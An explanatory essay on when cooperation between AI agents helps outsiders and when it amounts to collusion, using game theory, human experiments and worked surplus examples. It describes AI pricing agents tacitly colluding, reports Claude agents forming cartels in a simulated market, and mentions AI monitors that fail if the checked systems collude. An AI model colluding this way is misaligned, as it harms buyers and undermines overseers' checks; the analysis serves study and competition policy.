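# Cooperation Between AI Agents: When It Benefits Outsiders and When It Benefits Only the Agents' Principals

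## AI agents, their principals and the outsiders their cooperation affects

An AI agent is a software system that acts for someone, for example by ordering stock, setting prices or negotiating a contract, without a person approving each step. As more firms use agents, the agents deal with each other more, often with the same counterpart repeatedly. Two agents that deal repeatedly can usually earn more for their firms by cooperating than by each taking as much as it can in every deal. Their cooperation may benefit or harm people who have no part in it.

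In one invented example, two regional haulage companies each carry the last leg of the other's long-distance deliveries, and each has its own AI agent to schedule its lorries. Every week, each agent can hold a lorry back to deliver the other company's parcels on time, as promised, or use it for its own company's customers and let the other's parcels wait. In a second invented example, two companies sell heating oil in the same town, and each has its own AI agent to set its prices. Every week, each agent can keep its price high or undercut the other.

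In both pairs, each agent cooperates only as long as the other does, which is called reciprocity or conditional cooperation. This raises the profits of all four companies, and someone who saw only the agents' decision rules and those profits could not tell the two pairs apart. The pairs differ in how they affect outsiders, since the hauliers' customers get their parcels on time while households in the town pay more for oil.

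An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, here a haulage or oil company. The insiders are the cooperating agents and their principals. The outsiders are the people affected by the cooperation who have no agent taking part in it. A household with its own shopping agent is still an outsider in the oil market if that agent can only take or leave the posted price. In economics, an externality is a gain or loss to someone who took no part in the decision that caused it. The hauliers' reciprocity produces a positive externality, and the oil sellers' produces a negative one. The oil sellers' arrangement is also collusion, which means that parties who ought to compete cooperate at the expense of others. Collusion is explicit if the parties agree on it and tacit if it arises without communication.

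### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has a standard model for both pairs, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the payoffs below in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Here they can stand for thousands of dollars of weekly profit.

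| One player's payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| This player cooperates | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| This player defects | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. R must also exceed the average of T and S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. With these numbers, the average is 2.5 and R is 3.

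Suppose the two oil sellers meet in the market only once. If the rival keeps its price high, undercutting earns 5 instead of 3. If the rival cuts its price, cutting too earns 1 instead of 0. Defecting earns more either way, and the rival's agent can reason the same way, so both companies end up with 1 when they could have had 3. The hauliers face the same problem, with late parcels in place of low prices. In this model, "cooperate" always means cooperate with the other player, so in the oil market it means keeping the price high, which is what the buyers would complain about.

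Undercutting is less attractive when the same two agents meet every week with no fixed last meeting. An agent that undercuts its rival still earns 5 instead of 3 that week, but the rival sees the lower price and lowers its own in response. If the rival keeps its price low from then on, the agent that cheated earns 1 a week instead of 3. It gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later week, so cheating pays only if later weeks count for little, either because the relationship will probably end soon or because the principal much prefers money now. If both agents know which meeting will be the last, the threat of lower prices later no longer deters cheating. Neither has anything to lose by undercutting in the last round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

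Axelrod tested reciprocity by inviting game theorists to submit programs that would play the repeated game against each other. The first tournament had fourteen programs and a random rule, and the second had sixty-two entries. Tit for Tat, a very simple program, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Axelrod points out that the players in this theory need not be rational or choose consciously, and he applies the model to bacteria as well as to nations. They do need some way to recognise each other and respond to what the other did. So two pricing agents in the oil market could hold prices up without anything a court would recognise as an intention to do so.

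The agents' interests don't always match those of their principals either. In Axelrod's best-known historical case, the trench warfare of the First World War, small units that faced each other for long periods disobeyed their high commands by not shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. An AI agent might also reciprocate in a way that costs its principal money. That principal can at least rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off, which the households buying oil cannot do.

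### Cooperation that the public does not want

Doubt about whether such cooperation is good goes back to the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name. According to INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, the mathematician Albert Tucker devised the story for psychology students at Stanford University, recasting a game by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher. The economist Eric Rasmusen (2005) lists Tucker's unpublished notes, titled "A Two-Person Dilemma", under May 1950.

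The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry opens with a prosecutor who makes the same offer to each of two prisoners. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, the prosecutor gets two convictions but arranges early parole for both. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on firearms charges. The prisoners cooperate by staying silent. When both do, they are better off than if both had confessed, but supposing they are guilty, this is the worst outcome for everybody else. The prosecutor designed the offer to keep the prisoners from acting on their common interest.

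Axelrod draws the same conclusion from the story. He writes that it is good for society that the two accomplices are unlikely to be in the same position again soon, because this gives each a reason to betray the other. He adds that a criminal gang can undo the prosecutor's work by punishing members who talk. Solving the prisoners' dilemma in this way benefits the accomplices but harms the public.

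Economists knew of the problem long before game theory. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that people of the same trade seldom meet, even for amusement, without the conversation ending in a conspiracy against the public or some scheme to raise prices. Smith thought no law could prevent such meetings without violating liberty and justice, but that the law should do nothing to make them easier. His traders had to meet to conspire, but in a repeated game they could collude without meeting, as long as each could see what the other charged.

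The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's book *The Emergence of Norms* (1977) explains many social norms, such as keeping promises and paying taxes, as ways out of prisoner's dilemmas. It also has a short passage on how other norms keep people in one. *Where Do Norms Come From?*, Cass Sunstein's review of the book, calls this point important and underappreciated. Its example is the antitrust laws, which forbid competitors to make the agreement that would get them out of their dilemma.

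Axelrod says at the start of his book that his theory does not require cooperation to be "desirable from the point of view of the rest of the world". He notes that most forms of corruption are cooperation that the participants welcome, and suggests applying the theory in reverse to stop businesses from fixing prices. A reformer who wants more cooperation should make dealings last longer and happen more often, and help each party see what the other did. A competition authority would therefore want shorter, less frequent dealings in which each party sees less of what the other did.

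In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath uses externalities to explain why society should want anyone to stay in a dilemma. If two sellers both charge more than the price at which supply meets demand, both have unsold goods at the end of the day, and each could sell its whole stock by charging a little less. When one does so, the other has to follow, and both earn less than before. But buyers gain, and everyone else in the economy can learn from the resulting prices how scarce things are. Heath therefore describes market competition as a collective action problem that society has turned into an institution and protects by law.

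Heath considers competition healthy only when its benefits to others outweigh what the competitors lose. In sport, hard training and performance-enhancing drugs create the same kind of rivalry, because once one athlete takes up either, the others must follow or lose. Training gives spectators a better contest and is bearable for the athletes, while the drugs ruin the athletes' health. The competitors' intentions are the same in both cases, so Heath attributes the difference to the rules. Heath's test can also be applied to cooperation by comparing what insiders gain with what happens to outsiders. But the total can be positive even when every outsider is worse off, and whether that is acceptable is a separate judgement.

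### Cooperation as a problem in AI research

Research on AI approached these questions with an emphasis on the benefits of cooperation. Many problems, from traffic to pandemics, persist because parties who could all gain fail to cooperate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of research to help humans and machines cooperate better. It defines the field's aim as helping individuals find ways to improve their joint welfare, and describes the problem as fairly well defined once the situation and the set of agents are given. Which outcomes count as successes therefore depends on who is in the set, and the high price is a success if the set contains only the two oil companies and their agents.

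Dafoe and colleagues devote a section of their paper to the downsides of better cooperation. Greater skill at cooperating can itself harm people outside the cooperating group. Reputation systems on hidden online markets help criminals trust each other. Bidders in an auction can collude on their bids, and interest groups can work together to transfer wealth to themselves from the rest of society without producing more. Cooperation can also undermine useful competition. Societies forbid students to share answers in exams and firms to coordinate prices, because competition in those settings rewards effort, reveals private information and directs resources to where they are most useful.

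Despite these cases, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative skill tend to make people better off on balance. They argue that cooperation benefits the cooperators directly, while harm to those left out is a secondary effect that will often be smaller. Threats and deception draw on many of the same skills, but if everyone gets better at them, the improvements largely cancel, as they do when two chess players both train, whereas gains in cooperation add up. They also appeal to history, in which larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

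These arguments are about averages, and they depend on gains in cooperative skill being "broadly distributed". In the oil market, the sellers have agents that can reciprocate and the households have nothing comparable, so no improvement on the buyers' side offsets the sellers' advantage. The historical evidence is also mixed, since the same paper names competition between groups as a likely driver of those large cooperative structures. Dafoe and colleagues say that the strength of their first argument depends on the social context, and they leave open which gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. The hypothesis may well be right about cooperative skill in general, but it cannot show whether a particular pair of agents is doing harm.

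Five years later, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) listed collusion, or unwanted cooperation, as one of three basic ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. The other two are miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues call markets the "quintessential case" of collusion between parties whose interests partly clash. They also worry about safety schemes in which one AI system checks another, since these work only if the two systems do not collude.

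Collusion usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, often in breach of a law or rule. Hammond and colleagues give several reasons why AI systems may not fit that description. It can be hard to say that a simple trading program intends anything. Existing law may not cover what the agents do. The line between explicit and tacit collusion may blur when agents communicate in ways unlike human talk. Agents may also collude without their developers wanting it, because a system that learns from its results may discover that colluding is profitable. Hammond and colleagues therefore speak of unwanted cooperation when they discuss AI agents. The term is broad enough to include a cartel that nobody planned, but it doesn't specify who must object to the cooperation. The oil companies, for example, are content with their high price.

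The two aims also conflict in practice. Will Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that Anthropic's Claude agents began to form illegal cartels in a simulated market after the company trained them to resist exploitation by other agents. Anderson wants agents that gain the benefits of coordination without secretly colluding, and says researchers are far from knowing how to strike this balance.

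### What a judge of a real case has to find out

A competition authority investigating a market, or a company about to let an agent set its prices, needs to know whether cooperation would last before measuring its harm, and what keeps prices up before choosing a remedy. A remedy aimed at reciprocity, for example, won't work if something else keeps prices up.

1. Can reciprocity sustain the cooperation at all? This depends on how often the agents meet, how well each can see what the other did, and how much future profit matters to their principals.
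2. What do insiders and outsiders each gain or lose, compared with what would happen if the agents did not cooperate?
3. If outsiders gain, which features of the market produce that gain, and would it survive a change in them?
4. Do the AI agents in question really behave this way, or does only the theory predict it?
5. Is reciprocity the cause? Two oil sellers may charge the same high price because crude oil has become dearer, or because both bought the same pricing software.
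6. Which change to the rules of the interaction would protect outsiders and leave cooperation like the hauliers' intact?
7. Who has to answer to the outsiders for harm that remains, and how can people with no agent in the deal make their claim heard?

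## Checking whether reciprocity can sustain the cooperation

Whether reciprocity can keep two agents from cheating depends on the payoffs and on the weight given to later rounds. Economists measure that weight with the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a dollar in the next round counts as 90 cents now, and a dollar in the round after that counts as 81 cents.

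The discount factor δ combines interest with the risk that the dealings end. If r is the interest rate per round and p is the chance of another round, then δ = p/(1 + r). If two companies have a 75% chance of dealing with each other again next week, and a week's interest is negligible, their discount factor is 0.75.

### The critical discount factor

Suppose both agents follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects, then defect in every round that follows. An agent that keeps cooperating earns the reward R in every round. In today's terms, this is worth

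R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

An agent that cheats today earns the temptation payoff T once. From the next round on, its rival always defects. The agent's best reply is to defect too, because the punishment payoff P is larger than the sucker's payoff S. Cheating is therefore worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives

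δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest value of δ at which cheating once brings no net gain. The numerator is what an agent gains in the round when it cheats. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, which the agent loses in each later round. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the critical discount factor is 2/4, or 0.5.

Under grim trigger, agents face the same situation in every round of unbroken cooperation, so we only need to check whether an agent would gain by defecting in the current round. The threat of permanent defection is also credible, because after any defection each agent expects the other to defect forever, and its best response is to defect too.

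No punishment in this game is harsher than permanent defection, since a player can always get at least P by defecting. Milder punishments therefore deter cheating only if the players are at least as patient as permanent defection requires. Suppose the two oil sellers answer an undercut with a price war of fixed length and then return to the high price. If the war lasts one week, a cheat gains 2 now and loses 2 a week later, so the cheat comes out ahead at any discount factor δ below 1. A two-week war deters cheating if δ is at least 0.62, and a three-week war if δ is at least 0.54. Tit for Tat, the winner of Axelrod's tournaments, requires a δ of at least 0.67 with these payoffs, because an agent playing against it can alternate between cheating and cooperating.

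None of these conditions includes the payoff of anyone outside the game. If the hauliers and the oil sellers have the same T, R and P, they have the same critical discount factor. Harm to outsiders affects the calculation only if it changes the insiders' own payoffs, for example through a fine, lost customers or a bad conscience.

### What can last and what will happen

A discount factor above the critical value makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. At every discount factor, two agents that defect in every round are also in equilibrium, meaning neither could gain by changing only its own behaviour.

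According to the folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that the game can produce, provided that each player gets more than it could secure for itself against hostile opponents. In the oil market, each seller can secure 1 a week by always undercutting, so patient sellers could keep the price high every week and earn 3 each. They could also take turns undercutting and average about 2.5 each, or follow an unequal pattern in which one averages 4 and the other 1.5.

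*Out of Sight is Out of Mind?* (Egberts, Engel and Fairfield, 2024) explains that, under the folk theorem, any level of contributions can be an equilibrium in games where people pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. The cooperation problem then becomes a coordination problem, because the players have to settle on one level. Sellers that want to keep prices up face the same difficulty. Each may be willing to charge more if the other does, but they still have to settle on a particular price, and the folk theorem doesn't provide a method for finding one.

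A failed check is therefore more informative than a passed one. If δ is below the critical value for grim trigger, the threat of later punishment cannot keep self-interested agents cooperating in every round, so their cooperation must have another explanation. Reciprocity is only one possible explanation among several when δ is above that value.

A known final round is weaker evidence against cooperation than backward induction suggests. Backward induction requires each player to be certain that the other cares only about its own payoff, and that the other is equally certain in return. Egberts and colleagues cite a 1982 result by David Kreps, Paul Milgrom and others, who showed that doubt on this point can be enough to support cooperation for much of a game with a known end. Two companies whose contract expires in December may therefore still be able to cooperate in the spring.

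### An experiment in which cooperation harms the public

Since the critical discount factor does not depend on outsiders' payoffs, people who care only about their own money should cooperate equally often whether or not their cooperation costs somebody else money. In *Conspiracy Against the Public*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018) tested this with 120 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway. The students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner. When a match ended, the computer assigned new partners. Each session had at least 31 matches. The instructions called the two choices A and B and did not mention prices or collusion.

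Half of the students played only for themselves. The other half had the same payoffs, but each time one of them defected, the experimenters also gave 25 units to the university's student organisation. One round of this second treatment paid as follows.

| Choices | First player | Second player | Student organisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 12 | 50 | 25 | 87 |
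| Both defect | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |

Mutual cooperation is best for the pair but worst for everyone combined. The critical discount factor is (50 − 40)/(50 − 25) = 0.4 in both treatments, well below the 0.75 that the lottery provided. Tit for Tat could also sustain cooperation with these payoffs. If players are purely self-interested, full cooperation is therefore possible in both groups, and there is no reason to expect the groups to differ.

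Over all rounds of the first match, the students cooperated 23% of the time when cooperation cost the organisation money and 44% of the time when it harmed nobody. Over all matches, they cooperated more when it cost the organisation money, 48% of the time compared with 37%. The rate in the group whose cooperation harmed nobody was only 37% even though the discount factor was nearly twice the critical value.

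The raw difference of 11 percentage points is significant only at the 10% level. When Johnsen and Kvaløy controlled for sex, age, field of study and membership of the organisation, and for the match and round of each choice, the estimate rose to 14 points, with a standard error of 5. Fourteen points is a third of the average cooperation rate in the experiment. The estimate was 2 points in the first ten matches, 16 in the next ten and 21 in the last eleven. Pairs also cooperated without interruption for a larger share of each match when the organisation paid for it.

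The reversal calls for caution. Each treatment had only three sessions of 20 students, who kept meeting each other, so one student's habits could spread through the session. The statistical tests allow for repeated choices by the same person but treat different people in a session as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The stakes were also small. Each defection gave the organisation about 33 cents, at about 75 units to the euro. Cooperation only denied the organisation that gain, whereas a cartel's customers suffer a loss. The journal version, *Conspiracy against the public* (Johnsen and Kvaløy, 2021), presents the result more cautiously. Its abstract reports that the harm "tends to increase" collusion, and that experienced players cooperated no less with the harm than without it.

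The experiment supports the conclusion that the students' concern for the organisation reduced cooperation in the first match but no longer did so by the later ones. It provides weaker evidence that harm to outsiders strengthens cooperation.

### Why harm to outsiders might bring insiders closer

Johnsen and Kvaløy expected the reversal because of a theory in Malmendier and Schmidt's *You Owe Me* (2017) about gifts that influence people at a third party's expense. In the theory, people care more about someone who treats them better than they expected, and less about someone who treats them worse than they expected.

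*You Owe Me*, a working paper by Malmendier and Schmidt (2012), describes the experiment behind the theory. A participant bought one of two products on behalf of a client, for a fixed wage. Before the choice, one of the two producers could send the buyer a small gift. The gift carried no information about the product, and the buyer and producer would not meet again in the next round. Buyers still chose the giver's product about twice as often as in rounds where gifts were impossible. Even when that product was plainly worse, almost half chose it, compared with fewer than 10% without gifts. The effect was much smaller when buyers were spending their own money. Buyers favoured the giver in 68% of cases, but in only 50% when the gift was three times as large. This fits the theory, because buyers had more reason to expect a gift that benefited them so much.

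In the Stavanger experiment, players who thought their partner might care about the student organisation would have expected less cooperation. A partner who cooperated anyway exceeded that expectation, and so came to matter more to the player.

A calculation with the same payoffs shows how strong such feelings would have to be. Suppose a player values each unit that goes to the organisation as much as a fifth of a unit of their own earnings. The temptation to defect rises from 50 to 55, and the value of mutual defection rises from 25 to 35. The critical discount factor rises from 0.4 to 15/20, or 0.75. This is exactly what the lottery provided, so any further concern for the organisation would make cooperation impossible to sustain for that player. If the player also values the partner's earnings at a fifth of their own, the critical discount factor falls back to 0.54. In this game, caring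 about the partner can therefore offset much of the effect of an equally strong concern for the public.

Real cartels sometimes give the same impression. Johnsen and Kvaløy cite lysine, an animal feed additive. Its five largest producers doubled the world price for several years and overcharged their customers by an estimated $140 million. Investigators recorded one member saying, "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy."

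The theory fits the timing of the students' choices, but Johnsen and Kvaløy inferred the change in expectations from those choices and did not measure it separately. The students may instead have learned from the first few matches that most people do not hold back for the sake of the organisation, and adjusted their choices.

### Other experiments with people

In games that people play only once, harm to an outsider usually reduces cooperation. Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, studied a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a passive third person who lost money if the players cooperated. Zhurakhovska's doctoral thesis, *Impartial Decision Makers and other Third Parties in Moral and Social Dilemmas* (2014), gives the details. The two players earned €5 each if both cooperated and €2.45 each if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector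 earned €10 and the cooperator nothing. In the main version, the outsider lost money even if only one player cooperated, much as a single firm's high price can hurt buyers.

Half of the players cooperated when there was no outsider. The rate fell to about 35% when the outsider lost €0.30, 20% when the loss was €2.10 and 13% when it was €4.80. Chance could explain the drop at the smallest loss, but not plausibly the larger drops. Zhurakhovska also reports a follow-up in which the outsider lost money only if both players cooperated, so either player could prevent the harm by defecting. Cooperation fell to 21% at the smallest loss and 4% at the largest. These players had already played the main version, which may have affected their choices.

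Players might have cooperated less only because they expected the other player to cooperate less too. To check this, the experimenters asked them to guess how many others would cooperate and paid them for accurate guesses. The two larger losses still reduced cooperation by 21 and 32 percentage points after controlling for these guesses. In the published article, Engel and Zhurakhovska attribute the effect to guilt, which they expect to be strongest when the players enrich themselves at the outsider's expense.

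*Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (Haucap, Heldman and Rau, 2022) reports a similar effect in a game in which players chose a high or a low price. When a third person would lose €3 of their €6 if both players chose the high price, 38% of players chose it, compared with 52% when there was no such harm. The difference came mainly from women, 32% of whom cooperated when it did harm and 52% when it did not. Among women, it came mainly from those who scored high on a test of proneness to guilt and shame. Men's rates, 46% with harm and 51% without, were too close to tell apart. In Stavanger, women made up two thirds of the students in the treatment with harm and half of the other students. If women there behaved as in Haucap and colleagues' experiment, this imbalance would have lowered the raw cooperation rate in the treatment with harm, at least at first.

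People's concern for outsiders also weakens when acting on it costs them money. *Coordination with third-party externalities* (Bland and Nikiforakis, 2015) studied one-shot games in which two players earn money only if they make the same choice, and that choice affects a third person. Players were more willing to give up income to avoid a large harm than a small one. But when their own incentives conflicted with the third person's interests, many seemed to ignore even large harms, including people who had shown concern for others in a separate task where they divided money. An earlier version, *Tacit Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities* (Bland and Nikiforakis, 2013), reported that a large majority would take an action that raised their own income only slightly, despite the harm it did.

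Repeated games offer outsiders less protection. Johnsen and Kvaløy summarise two experiments by Klaus Abbink and colleagues in which one player could bribe another at the expense of everyone else in the room. Bribery relationships formed over time despite the harm, but the harm did not make them stronger. In a third bribery experiment, by Abigail Barr and Danila Serra, participants offered fewer bribes when the harm to others was high and the instructions presented the game as corruption. Zhurakhovska's thesis describes a repeated game by Christoph Engel and Bettina Rockenbach in which groups of four paid into a common pot while three outsiders looked on. The groups cooperated no less when their contributions hurt the outsiders and no more when they helped them. The insiders seemed to be trying to increase their lead over the outsiders.

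*Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* cites several experiments in which people cheated more when they could do it together than when they were alone. Unlike members of a cartel, the partners in those experiments had no conflicting interests, so neither had anything to gain by betraying the other.

These studies suggest that conscience protects outsiders best in a single encounter, when the harm is obvious and avoiding it requires little sacrifice. It seems to protect them less once the two parties have a relationship to maintain, which is also when reciprocity starts to work. The Stavanger game was the only repeated game described here in which harm increased cooperation.

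These findings all concern people, most of them students. A pricing program that learns only from its own company's profit has no guilt to hold it back in the first round and forms no bond with a partner later. For such a program, the inequality alone is the right test. A language model that has learned from human writing may imitate the guilt, the loyalty or neither, and only experiments with the model itself can show which.

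### Conditions that help or hinder reciprocity

**Frequency of contact.** The more often two parties deal with each other, the sooner each can punish the other for cheating, and the closer the discount factor δ is to 1. At 5% yearly interest, δ is about 0.95 for a company that changes its prices once a year and about 0.9999 for one that changes them daily.

Even in a crowded market, cooperation requires less patience than that. Suppose ten equal companies sell the same good and share the highest profit the market can yield. One of them can take the whole profit for a day by charging slightly less than the others. After that, competition drives everyone's profit to zero. T is then the whole profit, R is a tenth of it and P is zero, so the critical discount factor is 0.9. With n companies it is 1 − 1/n. By this calculation, daily repricing would let more than 7,000 companies sustain a cartel.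 No one expects a cartel of that size, so impatience is rarely the obstacle, and a judge should spend more time on the other conditions.

AI agents can reprice many times a day, which pushes δ even closer to 1 if the agents take the future into account. The interest rate reflects the company's patience, but the agent acts on the goal that its instructions or training gave it. An agent built to maximise this week's revenue behaves as if δ were close to zero, however patient its owners are. An agent that starts each day without a record of earlier prices cannot punish yesterday's cheating. But replacing an agent does not necessarily end the relationship, since its successor may read the same price history and follow the same rule.

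**Visibility of moves.** Grim trigger works as calculated only if each agent sees the other's moves immediately and without error. Delay alone matters little. If a rival notices a secret price cut only after k rounds, the cheater earns T for k rounds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). At 5% yearly interest, cheating would become profitable only if the ten companies took more than about two years to notice it.

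Errors do far more damage. When few households order oil in a given week, a seller that cannot see its rival's discounts cannot tell weak demand from a secret price cut. Let q be the chance that a permanent price war starts after one seller cheats, and e the chance that it starts although nobody has cheated. Each week of cooperation earns a seller R − P more than a week of war, and cooperation survives an honest week with probability 1 − e. Ongoing cooperation is therefore worth W = (R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − e)) more than a war. Cheating gains T − R now and raises the chance of losing W by q − e, so it does not pay if

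T − R ≤ δ(q − e)W.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2e). If the sellers see everything, q is 1, e is 0 and the threshold is 0.5, as before. If cheating starts a war 30% of the time and an honest week does so 10% of the time, the threshold is 0.91. If cheating starts one only 20% of the time and the rate for honest weeks stays at 10%, the threshold reaches 1, so no amount of patience is enough.

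Software can read every price on a rival's website as soon as it changes, so the agents can observe these prices almost without error. They can't do this when companies quote discounts privately. The hauliers' agents face similar uncertainty, since a parcel may be late because the other company kept a lorry for its own customers or because the lorry broke down.

Larger groups cooperate less, and not only because their critical discount factor is higher. In the experiments in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025), cooperation fell as groups grew even though the critical discount factor was held constant. *Institutional authority and collusion* (Sonntag and Zizzo, 2014) offers two explanations for this effect in markets. With more firms, a single firm's price is a weaker signal that it is willing to collude. Firms also cannot punish only the one that cheated,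 because a price cut hurts every firm in the market.

An AI agent can track hundreds of rivals, which a sales manager cannot. This helps it identify a cheat, but punishing the cheat with a general price cut also hurts the sellers that cooperated. Software that quotes each customer a separate price might avoid this by offering discounts only to the cheat's customers. Faster monitoring does not solve the separate problem of getting the other sellers to follow the agent's signal to raise prices in the first place.

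**Similarity of the parties.** The party that gains least from cooperating is the most tempted to cheat. If two companies sell the same good and one has 80% of the market, the smaller one earns a fifth of the joint profit by cooperating but could take all of it for a day by undercutting. Its critical discount factor is 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the larger company and 0.5 for each of two equal ones. With daily repricing, both companies are easily patient enough to cooperate. Differences between companies do more to hinder coordination than to encourage cheating. A company with low costs usually prefers a lower price than one with high costs, and the two have to settle on a single price or pattern of prices, perhaps without being able to discuss it.

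AI agents may be more alike than the companies they work for. Two rivals with different costs and managers can buy agents that run on the same language model and give them nearly the same instructions. Each agent is then likely to take a price change by the other to mean roughly what it would mean by the same change, which could help them with the coordination problem that the folk theorem leaves open.

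## Adding up what insiders and outsiders gain and lose

The critical discount factor depends only on the insiders' payoffs, so finding how their cooperation affects outsiders takes a separate calculation. The first step is to list everyone the cooperation affects, including people who never deal with the agents. The second is to decide what would happen without cooperation, which serves as the baseline. The third is to work out how much each group gains or loses compared with that baseline, then add up the changes separately for insiders and outsiders.

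Economists usually measure buyers' gains by consumer surplus, which is the most buyers would be willing to pay minus what they actually pay. A household that would pay up to $90 for a drum of heating oil and gets it for $60 has a surplus of $30. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus the sellers' profits.

### Two markets with the same price and profit

The two oil sellers from the earlier example offer identical oil, so their products are substitutes, meaning that people buy one instead of the other. Suppose a drum costs either company $20 to supply, and the town buys 100 − p drums a week at a price of p dollars per drum.

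If the sellers compete, each can win every customer by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls to the cost of $20 a drum. The town buys 80 drums and the sellers make no profit. Buyers would have paid between just over $20 and almost $100 a drum, so the average surplus is $40 a drum and consumer surplus is 80 × $40 = $3,200.

If the sellers cooperate, they maximize their joint profit, (p − 20)(100 − p), by charging $60. They sell 40 drums at a margin of $40 each and earn $1,600, or $800 per company. Consumer surplus falls to $800, so buyers lose $2,400. The sellers gain $1,600 of this from the extra $40 that households pay on each drum they still buy. Nobody gains the other $800, which is the lost surplus on 40 drums that households no longer buy, although they valued each at more than it cost to supply.

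A seller that cheats by charging just under 60 earns nearly the whole 1,600 for a week. With T = 1,600, R = 800 and P = 0, the critical discount factor is 0.5.

The hauliers' products are complements, meaning that people buy them together. Suppose each haulier carries every pallet for half of a long route, and the customer pays them separately. Each half costs the haulier $10, so a pallet costs $20 in all. At a combined price of p dollars, customers send 100 − p pallets a week.

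When the hauliers act alone, each sets its own price and takes the other's as given. If the other charges b, a haulier that charges a earns (a − 10)(100 − a − b), which is largest when a = (110 − b)/2. When both follow this rule, each charges 36.67. Customers pay a combined price of 73.33 per pallet and send 26.67 pallets, and each haulier earns 711. A haulier that raises its price also reduces the other's sales, but has no reason to consider that loss. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described this problem in the nineteenth century.

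If the hauliers cooperate, each charges 30. Customers pay 60 and send 40 pallets, and each haulier earns 800. Together the hauliers gain about 178 and their customers gain about 444. In this market, an agent cheats by raising its price. If one haulier stays at 30, the other does best by charging 40 and earns 900. The critical discount factor is (900 − 800)/(900 − 711), or about 0.53.

| Weekly result | Oil sellers (substitutes) | Hauliers (complements) |
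|---|---|---|
| Price without cooperation | 20 | 73.33 |
| Price with cooperation | 60 | 60 |
| Profit per company without cooperation | 0 | 711 |
| Profit per company with cooperation | 800 | 800 |
| Consumer surplus without cooperation | 3,200 | 356 |
| Consumer surplus with cooperation | 800 | 800 |
| Change for the two companies | +1,600 | +178 |
| Change for buyers | −2,400 | +444 |
| Change in total surplus | −800 | +622 |
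| Critical discount factor | 0.5 | 0.53 |

The two markets start from different baselines but have the same price, sales, profits and consumer surplus once the agents cooperate. Reciprocity can sustain either arrangement at almost the same level of patience, but the oil sellers gain nine times as much from cooperating as the hauliers do. At least with these numbers, companies therefore have more reason to look for harmful cooperation than for helpful cooperation.

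### Four kinds of result

The hauliers' cooperation benefits both insiders and outsiders, while the oil sellers' costs outsiders more than insiders gain. Two other results are possible.

Outsiders may lose less than insiders gain. Suppose the oil sellers share a depot, which cuts the cost of a drum from 20 to 19. They also cooperate to raise the price from 20 to 22. They sell 78 drums and make a profit of 234, while buyers lose 158.

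Cooperation may also move money from outsiders to insiders without reducing their combined total. Suppose the town needs exactly 80 drums of oil a week and will pay at least $60 for each. Raising the price from $20 to $60 transfers $3,200 a week from households to the sellers, and nobody goes without oil.

| Case | Insiders | Outsiders | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauliers lower their combined price | +178 | +444 | +622 |
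| Oil sellers share a depot and raise the price slightly | +234 | −158 | +76 |
| Oil sellers raise the price and households buy as much as before | +3,200 | −3,200 | 0 |
| Oil sellers raise the price and households buy less | +1,600 | −2,400 | −800 |

Cost savings can offset a small price rise much more easily than a large one. If the oil sellers charged whatever price earned them the most, their cooperation would have to cut the cost of a drum from 20 to below about 7.6 for their gain to exceed the buyers' loss.

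A group can gain in total while some of its members lose. When the two hauliers lower their combined price, a third haulier that carries pallets over the whole route loses customers, even though outsiders as a group may still gain.

### Choosing a yardstick

The hauliers' cooperation and the shared depot both increase total surplus, the pure transfer leaves it unchanged, and the ordinary oil cartel reduces it. Only the hauliers' cooperation increases consumer surplus. If the standard is instead that cooperation must make no one worse off, even the hauliers' cooperation would fail if the third haulier lost business.

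Almost any change in a large market hurts somebody, so the third yardstick would rule out much useful cooperation. It is more practical when insiders compensate those who lose. The oil companies with the shared depot could pay households 158 and still be 76 better off, and the arrangement would then pass all three tests. But the companies have no reason to pay, and total surplus is the same whether they do or not.

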